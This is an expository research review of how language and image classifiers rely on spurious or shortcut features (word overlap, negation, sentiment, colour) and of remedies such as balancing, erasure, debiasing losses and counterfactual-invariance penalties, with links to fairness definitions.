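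The comparison is imperfect because the exclamation marks were added artificially, while the overlap was already in the data. Sentences with and without "!!" are otherwise of the same kinds, so a model is likely to do equally well on both. That might not hold for an irrelevant feature that occurs naturally. Reviews that mention "Titanic", for example, may well differ from other reviews in length, age and vocabulary, and these differences could make a model trained on one group do worse on the other. The experiment therefore shows that balancing is not enough for overlap, but not that it is enough for every irrelevant feature.

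Other results support the conclusion about overlap. When Rajaee and colleagues tested BERT on SNLI pairs with some overlap but less than 20%, it got 96.7% of the non-entailments right and only 55.5% of the entailments. They call this the reverse bias. The three debiasing methods they tried all improved accuracy on non-entailments with complete overlap, but none helped much with low-overlap entailments.

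They also trained BERT on small samples, and it quickly came to rely on overlap. With 512 examples per label, it classified all the entailments in HANS correctly but only 0.1% of the non-entailments. Balancing the sample across four levels of overlap raised accuracy on the non-entailments only to 15.8%, with large differences between training runs, and lowered accuracy on the entailments to 86.8%. Before any training on the task, the same model had shown little preference for either label, with accuracies of 57.5% and 53.1%. So the bias came from the task data, and balancing removed only a small part of it.

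### Erasure

Erasure is a more drastic remedy than balancing. This experiment uses iterative null-space projection, from *Null It Out* (2020), which first trains a linear classifier to predict the feature from the representation. The classifier's weights define a direction in representation space, and the method removes the component of each representation along that direction, so the classifier no longer works. A new classifier can often still find the feature along another direction, so the procedure repeats until none does better than chance.

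Joshi and colleagues applied it to RoBERTa-large models that they had trained on balanced data. After each round, they measured how well one linear classifier could still detect the feature and how well another did the inference task. When they removed overlap, detection dropped sharply after about 300 rounds, and so did task accuracy on high-overlap non-entailments. Accuracy over all pairs fell less. Removing the exclamation-mark feature hardly changed task accuracy. When they removed negation, task accuracy at first fell much less than it had with overlap, then dropped suddenly.

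The paper's explanation is that the model does not store a necessary feature separately from the things it combines with. If the model has learned what "not" does to the words around it, removing "not" also removes those combinations. This is plausible, but the method may also do damage by removing so much. Each round removes one dimension, so 300 rounds remove nearly a third of the representation's 1,024 dimensions. The paper does not report the effect of removing the same number of arbitrary directions.

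Ravuru and Srivastava later found a similar effect using LEACE, which calculates a single projection instead of searching round by round. Removing the shortcuts that BERT relied on in MNLI, which included overlap, negation and hypothesis length, lowered its MNLI accuracy by about 15 points. On SNLI, BERT's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 62.6%, while RoBERTa's fell only from 84.3% to 82.3%, so the loss depends on the model as well as on the features.

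The same method helped on a data set of online comments that the two researchers also studied. Most of the features it erased there were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which should not make a comment toxic by themselves. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 65.4%. One of the erased features was a list of insults, which are surely relevant to toxicity, so the test was not limited to irrelevant features. Still, erasure did harm where the features were relevant to the task and some good where most of them were not.

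### What a debiased model still represents

*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) reports that a shortcut was easier to detect inside models after they had become less dependent on it. The paper measures this with a compression score. Suppose we send someone a list of which pairs have complete overlap. On its own, the list takes one bit per pair. If the receiver has the model's representations, they can train a linear classifier on the part of the list that has already arrived and use it to predict the rest, so the message can be shorter. A score of 4 means that the message shrinks to a quarter of its length, and a score of 1 means that the representations don't help.

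Most of the methods they tested use a second, deliberately weak model that learns the shortcut.

- Debiased focal loss (DFL) gives each example a weight of (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the weak model assigns to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example that the weak model gets right with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.01. One where it gives the correct label only 30% has a weight of 0.49.
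- Product of experts (PoE) multiplies the two models' probabilities during training and uses the main model alone afterwards. If there are two labels and the weak model wrongly gives 90% to entailment, the main model has to give 90% to non-entailment just to make the combined prediction even.

For BERT on MNLI, the compression score for overlap was 1.9 before training on the task and 3.2 after ordinary training. Debiasing raised it to between 3.6 and 4.9, and raised accuracy on the lexical-overlap non-entailments in HANS from 38.9% to between 53% and 75%. Increasing γ, which makes DFL discount easy examples more strongly, raised the score further. On SNLI, however, two of the methods improved accuracy on HANS but lowered the overlap score.

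Joshi and colleagues think that necessary features explain this. A model that handles overlap well has to combine it with other information, and a classifier can recover the feature from the combination, just as anyone who reads "not good" can tell that it contains "not". An irrelevant feature has no such use, so it should fade once it stops predicting the label. They checked this with RoBERTa-large and obtained these compression scores:

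| Training method | Word overlap | Negation | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling to balance the data | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO (minimizes the loss on the worst group) | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |

The scores for overlap and negation fit the explanation, since none of the methods made either feature harder to detect. Some of the increases are too small to be informative. Mendelson and Belinkov reported standard deviations of up to 0.5 across runs when they measured overlap on MNLI, so a change from 3.5 to 3.6 is not evidence of an increase.

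The scores for the exclamation marks fit less well. The paper summarizes debiasing as making this feature harder to extract, but the score rose slightly with DFL, from 47.6 to 48.5, and fell by only a tenth with PoE. Only subsampling and group DRO, which both work directly with groups formed by feature and label, reduced it a lot. Even after subsampling, a linear classifier could detect the marks 97.7% of the time. So whether debiasing makes an irrelevant feature harder to extract from the representation depends on the method.

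An artificial task provides stronger evidence because the same feature can be made irrelevant or necessary. Each input is a sequence of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 1,000, and the feature is whether the symbol 2 occurs in it. In one version, the label is 1 if the first two symbols match and 0 otherwise, so the symbol 2 is irrelevant. In the other, the occurrence of a 2 reverses the label. Joshi and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on both versions and varied how strongly the 2 predicted the label. When the 2 was irrelevant, it became harder to detect as the correlation weakened, but when it reversed the label, it stayed easy to detect even with no correlation, since a network can't work out the label without it.

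### A feature that is sufficient for both labels

The second version of the artificial task also reveals a problem with the definition of spuriousness. Its rule is an exclusive or (XOR), so the label is 1 if either the first two symbols match or a 2 is present, but not both.

| First two symbols match | 2 present | Label |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 1 |
| no | no | 0 |
| yes | yes | 0 |
| no | yes | 1 |

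This table gives the PN and PS of the symbol 2 for label 1, provided that the 2 is added or removed after the first two places.

- For PN, we need sequences that contain a 2 and have label 1. Their first two symbols don't match. Removing the 2 always changes the label to 0, so PN = 1.
- For PS, we need sequences that have no 2 and have label 0. Their first two symbols don't match either. Adding a 2 always changes the label to 1, so PS = 1.

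The spuriousness of the feature is 1 − PS = 0. The same calculation for label 0 uses the sequences whose first two symbols match and gives the same result. By the paper's definition, the symbol 2 is therefore not spurious, although the paper uses it to model a necessary spurious feature. If the first two symbols match half the time, knowing that a sequence contains a 2 does not help predict its label.

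This happens because PS covers only examples that start with a different label. Adding a 2 to a sequence that already has label 1 would change its label, but such sequences do not count towards the PS for label 1. When there are only two labels, a feature that always reverses the label is therefore "sufficient" for both. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives the restriction to examples with a different label as part of the standard definition. PS measures how well a feature can produce a label that is missing, not how far we can trust the label whenever the feature is present.

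The restaurant grammar has the same problem. Its only non-negative reviews without "wasn't" say that something "was delicious". Changing "was" to "wasn't" makes all of them negative, so "wasn't" has a PS of 1 for negative sentiment. The calculation leaves out "wasn't disappointing", which is the reason not to trust the word. In real reviews the PS of "not" is probably low, but largely because a single "not" rarely turns a long favourable review into a negative one, which is not the reason "not" is a shortcut.

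Other measures avoid this problem. One is how often the label would be 1 if we put a 2 into every sequence, whatever its current label. If the first two symbols match half the time, this is 50%. Another is the joint probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is how often the label would be 1 with the 2 and 0 without it. This is also 50%, because both conditions hold only when the first two symbols differ. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021), one of the works from which Joshi and colleagues took their concepts, uses the joint probability to assess whether a representation is both non-spurious and efficient. The problem does not undermine the experiments, which compare a feature with a PN of zero to features with a high PN and never use a numerical value of PS.

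### The cost of counterfactuals and the lack of a remedy

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Finding out what label a text would have had with a different word in it requires people to label altered texts, which is expensive. And while the categories help to interpret results, they don't provide a way to train or test a model when the feature is necessary. Joshi and colleagues suggest training models so that each feature's PN and PS match those in the data, but they did not try this, and it would need edited examples that change one chosen feature at a time. They admit one could conclude that little can be done about necessary features.

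The alternative is to add the combinations that the training data lack. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs to MNLI, an increase of about 8%, using the same templates as HANS but different sentences. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI went from 84.1% to 84.4%. To test whether BERT had only memorised the templates, they repeated the experiment with some templates left out. BERT still did well on new sentences that began with adverbs such as "probably" and "certainly". But when they left out the passive premises that imply the hypothesis and kept those that don't, it scored 0% on the missing kind. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means no entailment.

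More pretraining on general text also helps. The talk *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) gives HANS accuracies of 62.5% for BERT and 77.1% for RoBERTa-large. But it also reports that pretrained models could not generalize to such tests once the few counterexamples were removed from their training data. Rajaee and colleagues seem to find the opposite. One of their debiasing methods trains a model a second time on difficult examples. Removing the 782 non-entailments with complete overlap from that second round lowered BERT's accuracy on HANS non-entailments only from 55.9% to 50.3%. However, the model had probably already seen those pairs, because the first round used all of MNLI.

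## Sentiment in product reviews, as cause and as effect

Word overlap and exclamation marks need different remedies because only overlap is relevant to the label. Irrelevant features can also need different remedies if their correlations with the label arose in different ways, which can happen even with a single feature and a single collection of texts. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with Amazon product reviews, labelled in one task by whether readers found the review helpful and in the other by whether the product has the category tag "Clothing". In both tasks, the model should ignore the review's sentiment.

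Readers vote on a review's helpfulness after reading it, so predicting helpfulness from the text is a causal-direction task, in which the input causes the label. Whether a product is clothing is settled before anyone reviews it, so predicting this category from the text is an anti-causal task, in which the label causes the input. A training penalty that made models less sensitive to sentiment when predicting helpfulness made them more sensitive to it when predicting the category.

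### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues define the property that a classifier needs in order to pass stress tests that change an irrelevant detail, such as "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food". Let Z be the attribute that shouldn't matter, and let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had had the value z and all else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

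f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

This is a condition on the classifier's predictions. *Informativeness and Invariance* applies the same term to the true label, for example when replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review does not change its sentiment.

Veitch and colleagues then divide the text into three parts according to how each relates to Z and to the label. With sentiment as Z, we can call the parts content, tone and mixture:

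| Part of the text | Does sentiment affect it? | Is it causally linked to the label? | Example for helpfulness | Example for category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | no | yes | exact measurements | "sleeve" |
| Tone | yes | no | "great" | "great" |
| Mixture | yes | yes | extra detail from an enthusiastic reviewer | "fits beautifully" |

A classifier is counterfactually invariant to sentiment if and only if it depends on the content alone. The division serves only to work out what an invariant classifier's predictions would look like, so nobody has to list what belongs to each part, which would be hopeless for real text.

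The parts can also be mixed within the same words or measurements. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) gives an example with two numerical inputs, X₁ = Z + noise and X₂ = Y − Z + noise, where Y is the quantity to predict. Both inputs depend on Z, but Z cancels when they are added, leaving Y plus noise, so the sum plays the role of the content.

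### Tracing the paths

We can't check counterfactual invariance directly in ordinary data, because each review exists in only one version. But an invariant prediction depends only on the content, so if the content is independent of sentiment, the prediction must be too. The causal graph determines when that independence holds.

Sentiment can be correlated with the label because of a common cause or because of selection. Product type is a common cause of sentiment and helpfulness if, for example, people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothes, and book buyers are also more likely to vote a review helpful. To illustrate selection, Veitch and colleagues imagine a data set that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating will be correlated in the data.

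There are three cases:

- **Causal direction with confounding.** One path is content → label ← common cause → sentiment, and another is content → label ← mixture ← sentiment. The label is a collider on both, so both are blocked as long as we don't condition on it. The prediction should be independent of sentiment over all the data.
- **Anti-causal, with confounding or selection.** With confounding, the path is content ← label ← common cause → sentiment. With selection, it is content ← label → inclusion in the data ← sentiment, and the data are already conditioned on inclusion. Both paths are open, and conditioning on the label blocks them. The path content ← label → mixture ← sentiment is blocked in any case, because the mixture is a collider. The prediction should be independent of sentiment within each label.
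- **Causal direction with selection.** The path content → label → inclusion ← sentiment is open, and conditioning on the label blocks it. But this also opens the path content → label ← mixture ← sentiment. Independence within each label therefore requires a further assumption, that the mixture does not affect the label.

Veitch and colleagues call the correlation "purely spurious" if the rest of the text adds no information about the label once we know the content and the sentiment. Only the third case needs this assumption.

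A small calculation shows what goes wrong if we use conditional independence in the first case. Suppose half of all reviews give details and, independently, half are about books. Book reviews are always positive and all others are negative. Readers find a review helpful if it gives details or is about a book.

| Gives details | Sentiment | Helpful | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | positive (book) | yes | 25% |
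| yes | negative (not a book) | yes | 25% |
| no | positive (book) | yes | 25% |
| no | negative (not a book) | no | 25% |

Half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones give details, so details and sentiment are independent overall. Among the helpful reviews, half of the positive ones give details but all of the negative ones do, because a negative review is helpful only if it gives details.

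A classifier that uses only the details is counterfactually invariant to sentiment, but its predictions are not independent of sentiment within the helpful reviews. To make them independent, it would have to ignore the details too. It would then give every review a 75% chance of being helpful, instead of 100% for reviews with details and 50% for reviews without.

The opposite mistake is to use marginal independence in an anti-causal task. In the numerical example, the sum X₁ + X₂ is independent of Z given Y, but it is correlated with Z overall whenever Y is correlated with Z. Even a classifier that always predicted the right product category would violate marginal independence if category and sentiment were correlated in the data.

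The derivation assumes that content and sentiment have no other connection, which is doubtful in the example of books and clothes. Book reviews differ in content from clothing reviews, so product type also creates an open path, content ← product type → sentiment, that does not go through the label. Enforcing independence would then remove useful content along with the sentiment. Veitch and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

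### The two penalties

To enforce the independence, they add a term to the usual training loss:

- Marginal penalty = the distance between the distribution of f(X) when Z = 0 and its distribution when Z = 1
- Conditional penalty = the same distance among examples with Y = 0, plus the same distance among examples with Y = 1

The distance measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar predictions are within groups and between groups. MMD is zero if the distributions are identical. A weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the experiments used values from 0 to 128. The method needs a record of Z in the training data, or a stand-in such as a star rating for sentiment, but it does not need pairs of edited reviews.

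A penalty of zero doesn't guarantee counterfactual invariance. Suppose a model raises its score for positive wording in reviews of shoes and lowers it equally for positive wording in reviews of coats. Its predictions could then have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews, even though changing the wording of any single review would change that review's score. Veitch and colleagues regard this gap as unavoidable without counterfactual data, so experiments are needed to show whether the penalties work in practice.

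*DISCO* (2025), a more recent method, also trains models to make predictions that are independent of unwanted attributes within each label.

### What the penalties did to the models

Veitch and colleagues trained BERT on several sets of reviews. In the first, they chose the spurious feature themselves so that they could produce exact counterfactuals. They added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words, such as turning "the" into "thexxxxx". The label was whether the reviewer gave four or five stars. The task is anti-causal because reviewers write the text to explain their score. They sampled the reviews so that the suffix and the label, each coded as 0 or 1, matched only 30% of the time, which meant a model could be right 70% of the time by predicting the opposite of the suffix.

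They then swapped the suffixes and counted how often the predicted label changed. The conditional penalty, which matches the causal graph, reduced the rate to 1.4% with little effect on accuracy. The lowest rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. A strong enough marginal penalty also kept the predicted probabilities stable, but it made accuracy very low.

In the second experiment, Z was the review's real sentiment, negative for one or two stars and positive for four or five. For the category task, Veitch and colleagues selected reviews so that 30% of the positive ones and 70% of the negative ones were for products tagged as clothing. For the helpfulness task, they counted a review as helpful if its votes exceeded a threshold, and set different thresholds for positive and negative reviews to get the same percentages.

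The second procedure only imitates confounding. Because the threshold depends on the star rating, the rating directly affects the label and there is no common cause. The experiment still tests the right prediction, since the label is also a collider on the path content → label ← sentiment. But it provides little evidence about how strong real confounding is or what form it takes.

The stress test replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa, using fixed lists. In both tasks, models with a lower value of the matching penalty were less sensitive to the change. In the category task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive than it was without any penalty.

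The percentages may explain this effect, which Veitch and colleagues call strange. Since clothing is more common among the negative reviews, a model that recognises clothing from the content will predict it more often for those reviews. The marginal penalty pushes the model to predict clothing equally often for positive and negative reviews. It can do so by treating positive wording as evidence for clothing, which offsets the difference in content but makes the model depend on sentiment.

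Another experiment tested the models on data in which the correlation between sentiment and label had changed. The two matched in 30% of the training examples, and the match varied across the test sets. A classifier that always predicted the opposite of the sentiment would be right 70% of the time on data like the training data, but only 20% of the time on a test set with an 80% match. The models trained without a penalty lost much of their accuracy as the match increased. In the helpfulness task, the model relied on sentiment so much that its accuracy fell below chance on the 80% test set.

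In each task, the matching penalty gave the best accuracy on the worst test set. It also slightly lowered accuracy on data like the training data, as we would expect when a model stops using a feature that is predictive there.

### When the invariant classifier is the best choice

These results fit a theorem in the same paper about which changes an invariant classifier can withstand. The theorem covers environments that have the same causal graph and label frequencies but may differ in the rule that selects the data or in the distribution of the common cause, as when books are rare in training but common when the classifier is used. Under certain conditions, the invariant classifier with the lowest loss in training also has the lowest loss of any invariant classifier in each of these environments.

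In an anti-causal task, the best prediction from the content stays the same across these environments. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label given the content depends on how common each label is and how often each label produces that content, and neither changes.

In a causal-direction task with selection only, the theorem requires the correlation to be purely spurious. With confounding only, it also requires the content and the common cause to affect the label additively. To see why, suppose that details make a review helpful for one type of product and unhelpful for another, and that leaving them out has the opposite effect. If 90% of the training reviews are for the first type, details predict the right label 90% of the time. If 90% of the new reviews are for the second type, they do so only 10% of the time, so a classifier that learned to rely on details would fail even if it ignored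 sentiment completely.

The theorem covers only invariant classifiers, so a classifier that uses sentiment might still be better. Veitch and colleagues prove that if the correlation is purely spurious and each sentiment occurs with more than one label, the invariant classifier also has the best worst-case performance of all classifiers. Any classifier that gains from using sentiment in one environment will lose in some other environment where the correlation is reversed.

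If the correlation is not purely spurious, invariance can discard information that is useful everywhere. In their counterexample, the input is 1 only if the label and Z are both 1. The phrase "fits beautifully" behaves roughly like this, because only a satisfied customer reviewing clothing would write it. The phrase therefore identifies the product as clothing, however sentiment and category are correlated. But a dissatisfied customer would not write it, so a classifier invariant to sentiment can't use it. If the input contained nothing else, that classifier would have to give every review the same probability.

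Even in the purely spurious case, the worst environment may never occur, and a shortcut that becomes a little less reliable can still be worth using, as with the colour of the ground behind a cow. In *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, Jiang and Veitch (2022) say that the best invariant classifier is unlikely to be the best in any given environment. They therefore train two components together, one meant to be invariant and one that captures the unstable information. A few labelled examples from a new environment are then enough to work out how much weight to give the unstable information.

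Their method uses several training environments instead of a record of Z, and it keeps the two components uncorrelated within each label. They developed it because a common alternative, predicting the label only from its causes, is useless if the label causes everything in the input, since no causes are left to predict from. They also expect invariance to help when label frequencies change. The theorem doesn't cover that case, but their experiments support the expectation.

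### The same conditions as definitions of fairness

The two independence conditions are also well-known definitions of fairness. Suppose a bank predicts who will repay a loan, and Z is the applicant's sex. Marginal independence is then demographic parity, which requires the predictions to have the same distribution for men and women. Conditional independence is equalized odds, which requires this among the people who would repay and, separately, among those who wouldn't. Counterfactual invariance corresponds to counterfactual fairness, which requires that each applicant's prediction would have been the same if their sex had been different.

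Demographic parity and equalized odds usually conflict. If men and women repay loans at different rates, even a perfect prediction violates demographic parity, though it satisfies equalized odds. In Veitch and colleagues' derivation, counterfactual fairness implies one or the other, depending on the causal graph. One could therefore treat counterfactual fairness as the basic requirement and use the graph to choose which condition to enforce. They leave open whether that would be ethically sound.

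Other researchers disagree about how closely counterfactual fairness is linked to demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which introduced the concept, gives conditions under which counterfactual fairness implies parity. Suppose the protected attribute A affects a measurement X according to X = αA + e, where e is independent of A. If we know A, X and α, we can recover e, and a prediction based only on e satisfies both definitions, but parity doesn't follow if we can't recover e.

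*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) makes the stronger claim that a predictor that satisfies either definition also satisfies the other after a minor modification. To get from parity to counterfactual fairness, it treats the predictor's output as a hidden background variable that the protected attribute does not affect. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) argues that neither definition implies the other in general. This is more convincing, because a causal model that defines the output as unaffected by the protected attribute may not describe the real applicants. A predictor can satisfy parity and still change its answer for every individual when the protected attribute changes, like the model that treats shoes and coats in opposite ways.

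The link does hold in particular graphs. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) identifies the graphs that make counterfactual fairness equivalent to various group measures. According to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025), counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in Berkeley's graduate admissions if there is no confounding. Women there had a lower overall admission rate, largely because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Demographic parity ignores the choice of department, so it would count the admissions as unfair even if each department admitted women and men at the same rate, and in this graph so would counterfactual fairness.

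### Whether negation in MNLI is a cause or an effect

It is fairly clear that readers vote on a review after reading it and that a product's category does not depend on what a reviewer writes. The direction of causation is harder to determine in MNLI, a natural language inference dataset in which "not" tends to go with contradiction. Veitch and colleagues treat MNLI as anti-causal, whereas Joshi and colleagues use a graph in which "not" helps determine the label.

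The case for treating natural language inference as anti-causal is that crowdworkers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right on 53.9% of the MNLI test examples from the same genres as the training data, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers relied on quick strategies, such as negating the premise.

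Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020) came close to intervening on those strategies when they built the Chinese data set *OCNLI*. They followed MNLI's procedure but gave different groups of writers different instructions. Under the original instructions, 582 of the 750 hypotheses with the Chinese word for "no" were contradictions. Another group had to write three contradictions for each premise and could use a negative word in only one of them. Negative words then disappeared from the list of strongest cues. "Only" took their place, and 179 of the 216 hypotheses containing one Chinese form of it were contradictions. The meaning of the words had not changed, so the correlation must depend largely on how the writers carried out the task.

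In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) propose the general rule that if someone produced one variable on the basis of another, the earlier variable is the cause. In question answering, the causal direction varies between data sets. In one well-known data set, workers wrote questions to fit passages that already contained the answers, and in another, people answered existing search queries.

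Jin and colleagues do not classify natural language inference, but under their rule the hypothesis is an effect of the label, because the worker wrote it to fit a known label. The premise is neither a cause nor an effect of the label. Workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, so the premise alone provides no information about the label.

The rule gives a different answer for some of the test data. Williams and colleagues had four more people label each pair in the development and test sets, and took the majority of the five labels as correct. Those four people read the text first, so their labels are effects of it. The majority agreed with the writer's label for 92.6% of pairs. Pairs in the training set have only the writer's label.

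*Informativeness and Invariance* calls the direction of causation "somewhat vexed" because we can think either of a writer who had the label in mind or of an annotator who has to read the text to find it. Even review sentiment has been treated both ways. Jin and colleagues class it as anti-causal, and *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf, 2018) classes inferring sentiment from behaviour in general the same way. But in the restaurant grammar, the words determine the sentiment.

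The two views of MNLI involve different counterfactuals. Joshi and colleagues imagine deleting "not" from a finished sentence, which often changes the correct label. They object that the main results of Veitch and colleagues assume purely spurious correlations, and consider these less common in language tasks than correlations with necessary features.

Veitch and colleagues, however, define Z as whether the writer intended to use negation, and treat the word itself as a sign of that intention. If the writer of "The differential will not grow" had decided against negation, they might have written "The differential will stay the same". The label would still be contradiction, so the prediction should not change. Counterfactual invariance is a reasonable goal for this change in intention, though not for deleting the word.

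The experiment on MNLI doesn't settle which view is right. Veitch and colleagues grouped the pairs by label and by whether the hypothesis contained a negation word. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and only slightly reduced overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty brought no improvement. They had predicted this from the anti-causal graph, but the other view leads to nearly the same prediction. If "not" helps to determine the label, a good model should predict contradiction more often when the word is present, which the marginal penalty discourages and the conditional penalty does not. A perfect model would recognise every contradiction, with or without a negation word, so it would satisfy conditional independence while still using the word.

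An imperfect model can also reduce the conditional penalty by getting worse at the easy cases. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer for every pair, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero. The penalty may be useful under either view, but a low value doesn't mean that the model handles negation correctly.

On the anti-causal view, new data should be collected with different instructions to the writers, though one habit can replace another, as happened with "only" in the Chinese data. If negation instead helps determine the label, new data should include more of the rare combinations, such as double negatives that do not contradict the premise. Neither view justifies simply deleting the easy examples. Gururangan and colleagues would rather balance words like "no" across the labels, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in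 the other two labels and create a new shortcut.

The direction of causation may also affect how much a language model gains from unlabelled text. Jin and colleagues reviewed published attempts to improve models this way and found an average gain of 1.70 points in 50 anti-causal cases and 0.04 in 55 causal ones. This fits the theory, since unlabelled text should be more informative about a label that helped produce it, but the gains varied widely and the published studies may not be representative. Jin and colleagues advise anyone who collects language data to record which variable came first. For MNLI, that would mean separate entries for the training labels and the labels readers added to the test data.

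## Coloured digits, lit toys and birds on backgrounds

The right penalty for the product reviews depended on why sentiment was correlated with the label. The same question arises with images, often for several attributes at once. In satellite photographs, for example, both the year and the region affect how the ground looks, but perhaps only the region is correlated with the land use that a classifier has to identify. Kaur and colleagues developed a general method for such cases and tested it on pictures of digits, toys and birds with artificial correlations.

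### Four relations between an attribute and the label

All the causal graphs in the scheme have the same core. The real features, such as the shape of a digit, cause the label. The real features and the attributes, such as colour or lighting, together produce the image. No attribute causes the label, which leaves four possible relations between an attribute and the label. Tracing the paths, as with the reviews, shows when the real features are independent of the attribute:

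| Relation | Link between attribute and label | Independent overall? | Independent within each label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | none | yes | yes |
| Label-caused | label → attribute | no | yes |
| Confounded | label ← common cause → attribute | yes | no |
| Selected | label → inclusion in the data ← attribute | no | yes |

A classifier that relied only on the real features would show the same independences, so these are the constraints to impose on a model. The paper calls the relation a "Causal" shift when the label causes the attribute, a name that is easy to misread as meaning the reverse.

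Kaur and colleagues judge the relation between an attribute and the label from how people collected the data. They treat the region in a satellite data set as confounded, because some regions and the land uses typical of them are easier to photograph. In a set of tumour slides they treat the hospital as independent of the label, since hospitals differ in how they stain and scan the tissue. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, however, the hospital was correlated with pneumonia, so an attribute's relation to the label can differ between data sets. Kaur and colleagues class negation in MNLI as label-caused, which agrees with Veitch and colleagues.

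### Building the image sets

Colored MNIST, the coloured-digit problem from the start of the report, is made in three steps. The first sorts handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. The second flips the labels of a random 25% of them. The third colours each digit red or green according to its label after the flips, which makes colour a label-caused feature. Colour matches that label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Because of the flips, no classifier can exceed 75% accuracy using shape alone.

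We can check the constraint with these numbers. Suppose red is the usual colour for the label "high", and a classifier reads every shape correctly. In the first training environment, it classifies 70% of the red digits as high (0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25%) but only 30% of the green ones, so its answers are correlated with colour overall. Among the digits labelled high, it classifies 75% as high whether they are red or green. A marginal penalty would therefore penalise this classifier even though it relies on shape, as we want, while a conditional penalty would not.

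In Rotated MNIST, all the digits in an environment are rotated by the same angle, which is 15° or 60° in training and 90° in the test. The angle is unrelated to the label, so rotation is an independent attribute. Kaur and colleagues combined the two data sets, so the test digits have both a reversed colour correlation and an angle not seen in training.

Small NORB consists of photographs of toys from five categories, taken under different lighting and from different directions. Kaur and colleagues made lighting a label-caused attribute by tying it to the category, with a correlation of 0.9 in one training environment and 0.95 in the other. They removed the correlation from the test environment. The direction of the camera around the toy, or azimuth, is an independent attribute because it differs between environments but does not depend on the category.

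Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of one set of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds from another. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are two kinds of forest. In training, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Each background was chosen based on the bird, so the background is label-caused. The usual score is worst-group accuracy over the four combinations of bird and background. To make a version with two attributes, Kaur and colleagues darkened about half of the training pictures and added rain to all the test pictures, regardless of the bird.

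### When the environments differ in their real features

The table of constraints assumes that the real features have the same distribution in every environment, but they may not. For example, more women may go to one hospital than to another, and the small NORB environments contain different toys.

Suppose one NORB environment has 100 pictures of one toy truck, and the other has 100 pictures of a different truck. The first truck appears in the usual lighting for trucks in 90 of its pictures and the second in 95. If we pool the pictures, the first truck makes up 49% of those in the usual lighting (90 of 185) but 67% of the rest (10 of 15). Lighting is now correlated with the truck's shape, although every picture has the same label and neither environment has this correlation on its own. A penalty on the pooled data would push a model to ignore some of the features that make these toys recognisable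 as trucks.

In the causal graph, the environment creates an open path between the real features and the attribute. Conditioning on the environment blocks this path, so Kaur and colleagues recommend applying the same constraints within each environment whenever the training data include environment labels. Doing so does little harm when the environments have the same real features.

### Why no single constraint fits every relation

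Neither kind of independence holds in all four rows of the table of relations. Kaur and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem about risk-invariant classifiers, which have the same average loss in every environment of some family. Here the family contains all environments where the correlation between attribute and label may change but the relation between the real features and the label does not.

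Kaur and colleagues first prove that a risk-invariant classifier must satisfy every independence that the real features satisfy. If it violates one, its loss will be higher in some environment than in others. They then show that the required independence depends on how the attribute is related to the label. Under confounding, the classifier must satisfy marginal independence, which the real features violate if the attribute is label-caused or selected. In those two cases the right constraint is conditional independence, which is wrong under confounding. Any method that always enforces the same constraint will therefore fail on some data set. Kaur and colleagues suggest that this explains why, in earlier benchmark studies, methods that handled one kind of change well did badly with another.

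The theorem depends on the causal direction of the task. According to an appendix to the paper, conditional independence is valid for all four relations when the task is anti-causal, meaning that the label causes the real features. Many photographic tasks are arguably anti-causal, because a bird's species, for example, determines what it looks like, so a single constraint would be enough for them.

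Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, recommend conditional independence without drawing a causal graph. They prove that if a classifier's predictions are independent of the attribute within each label, its average loss is the same across all environments that have the same label frequencies and the same distribution of inputs for each combination of label and attribute.

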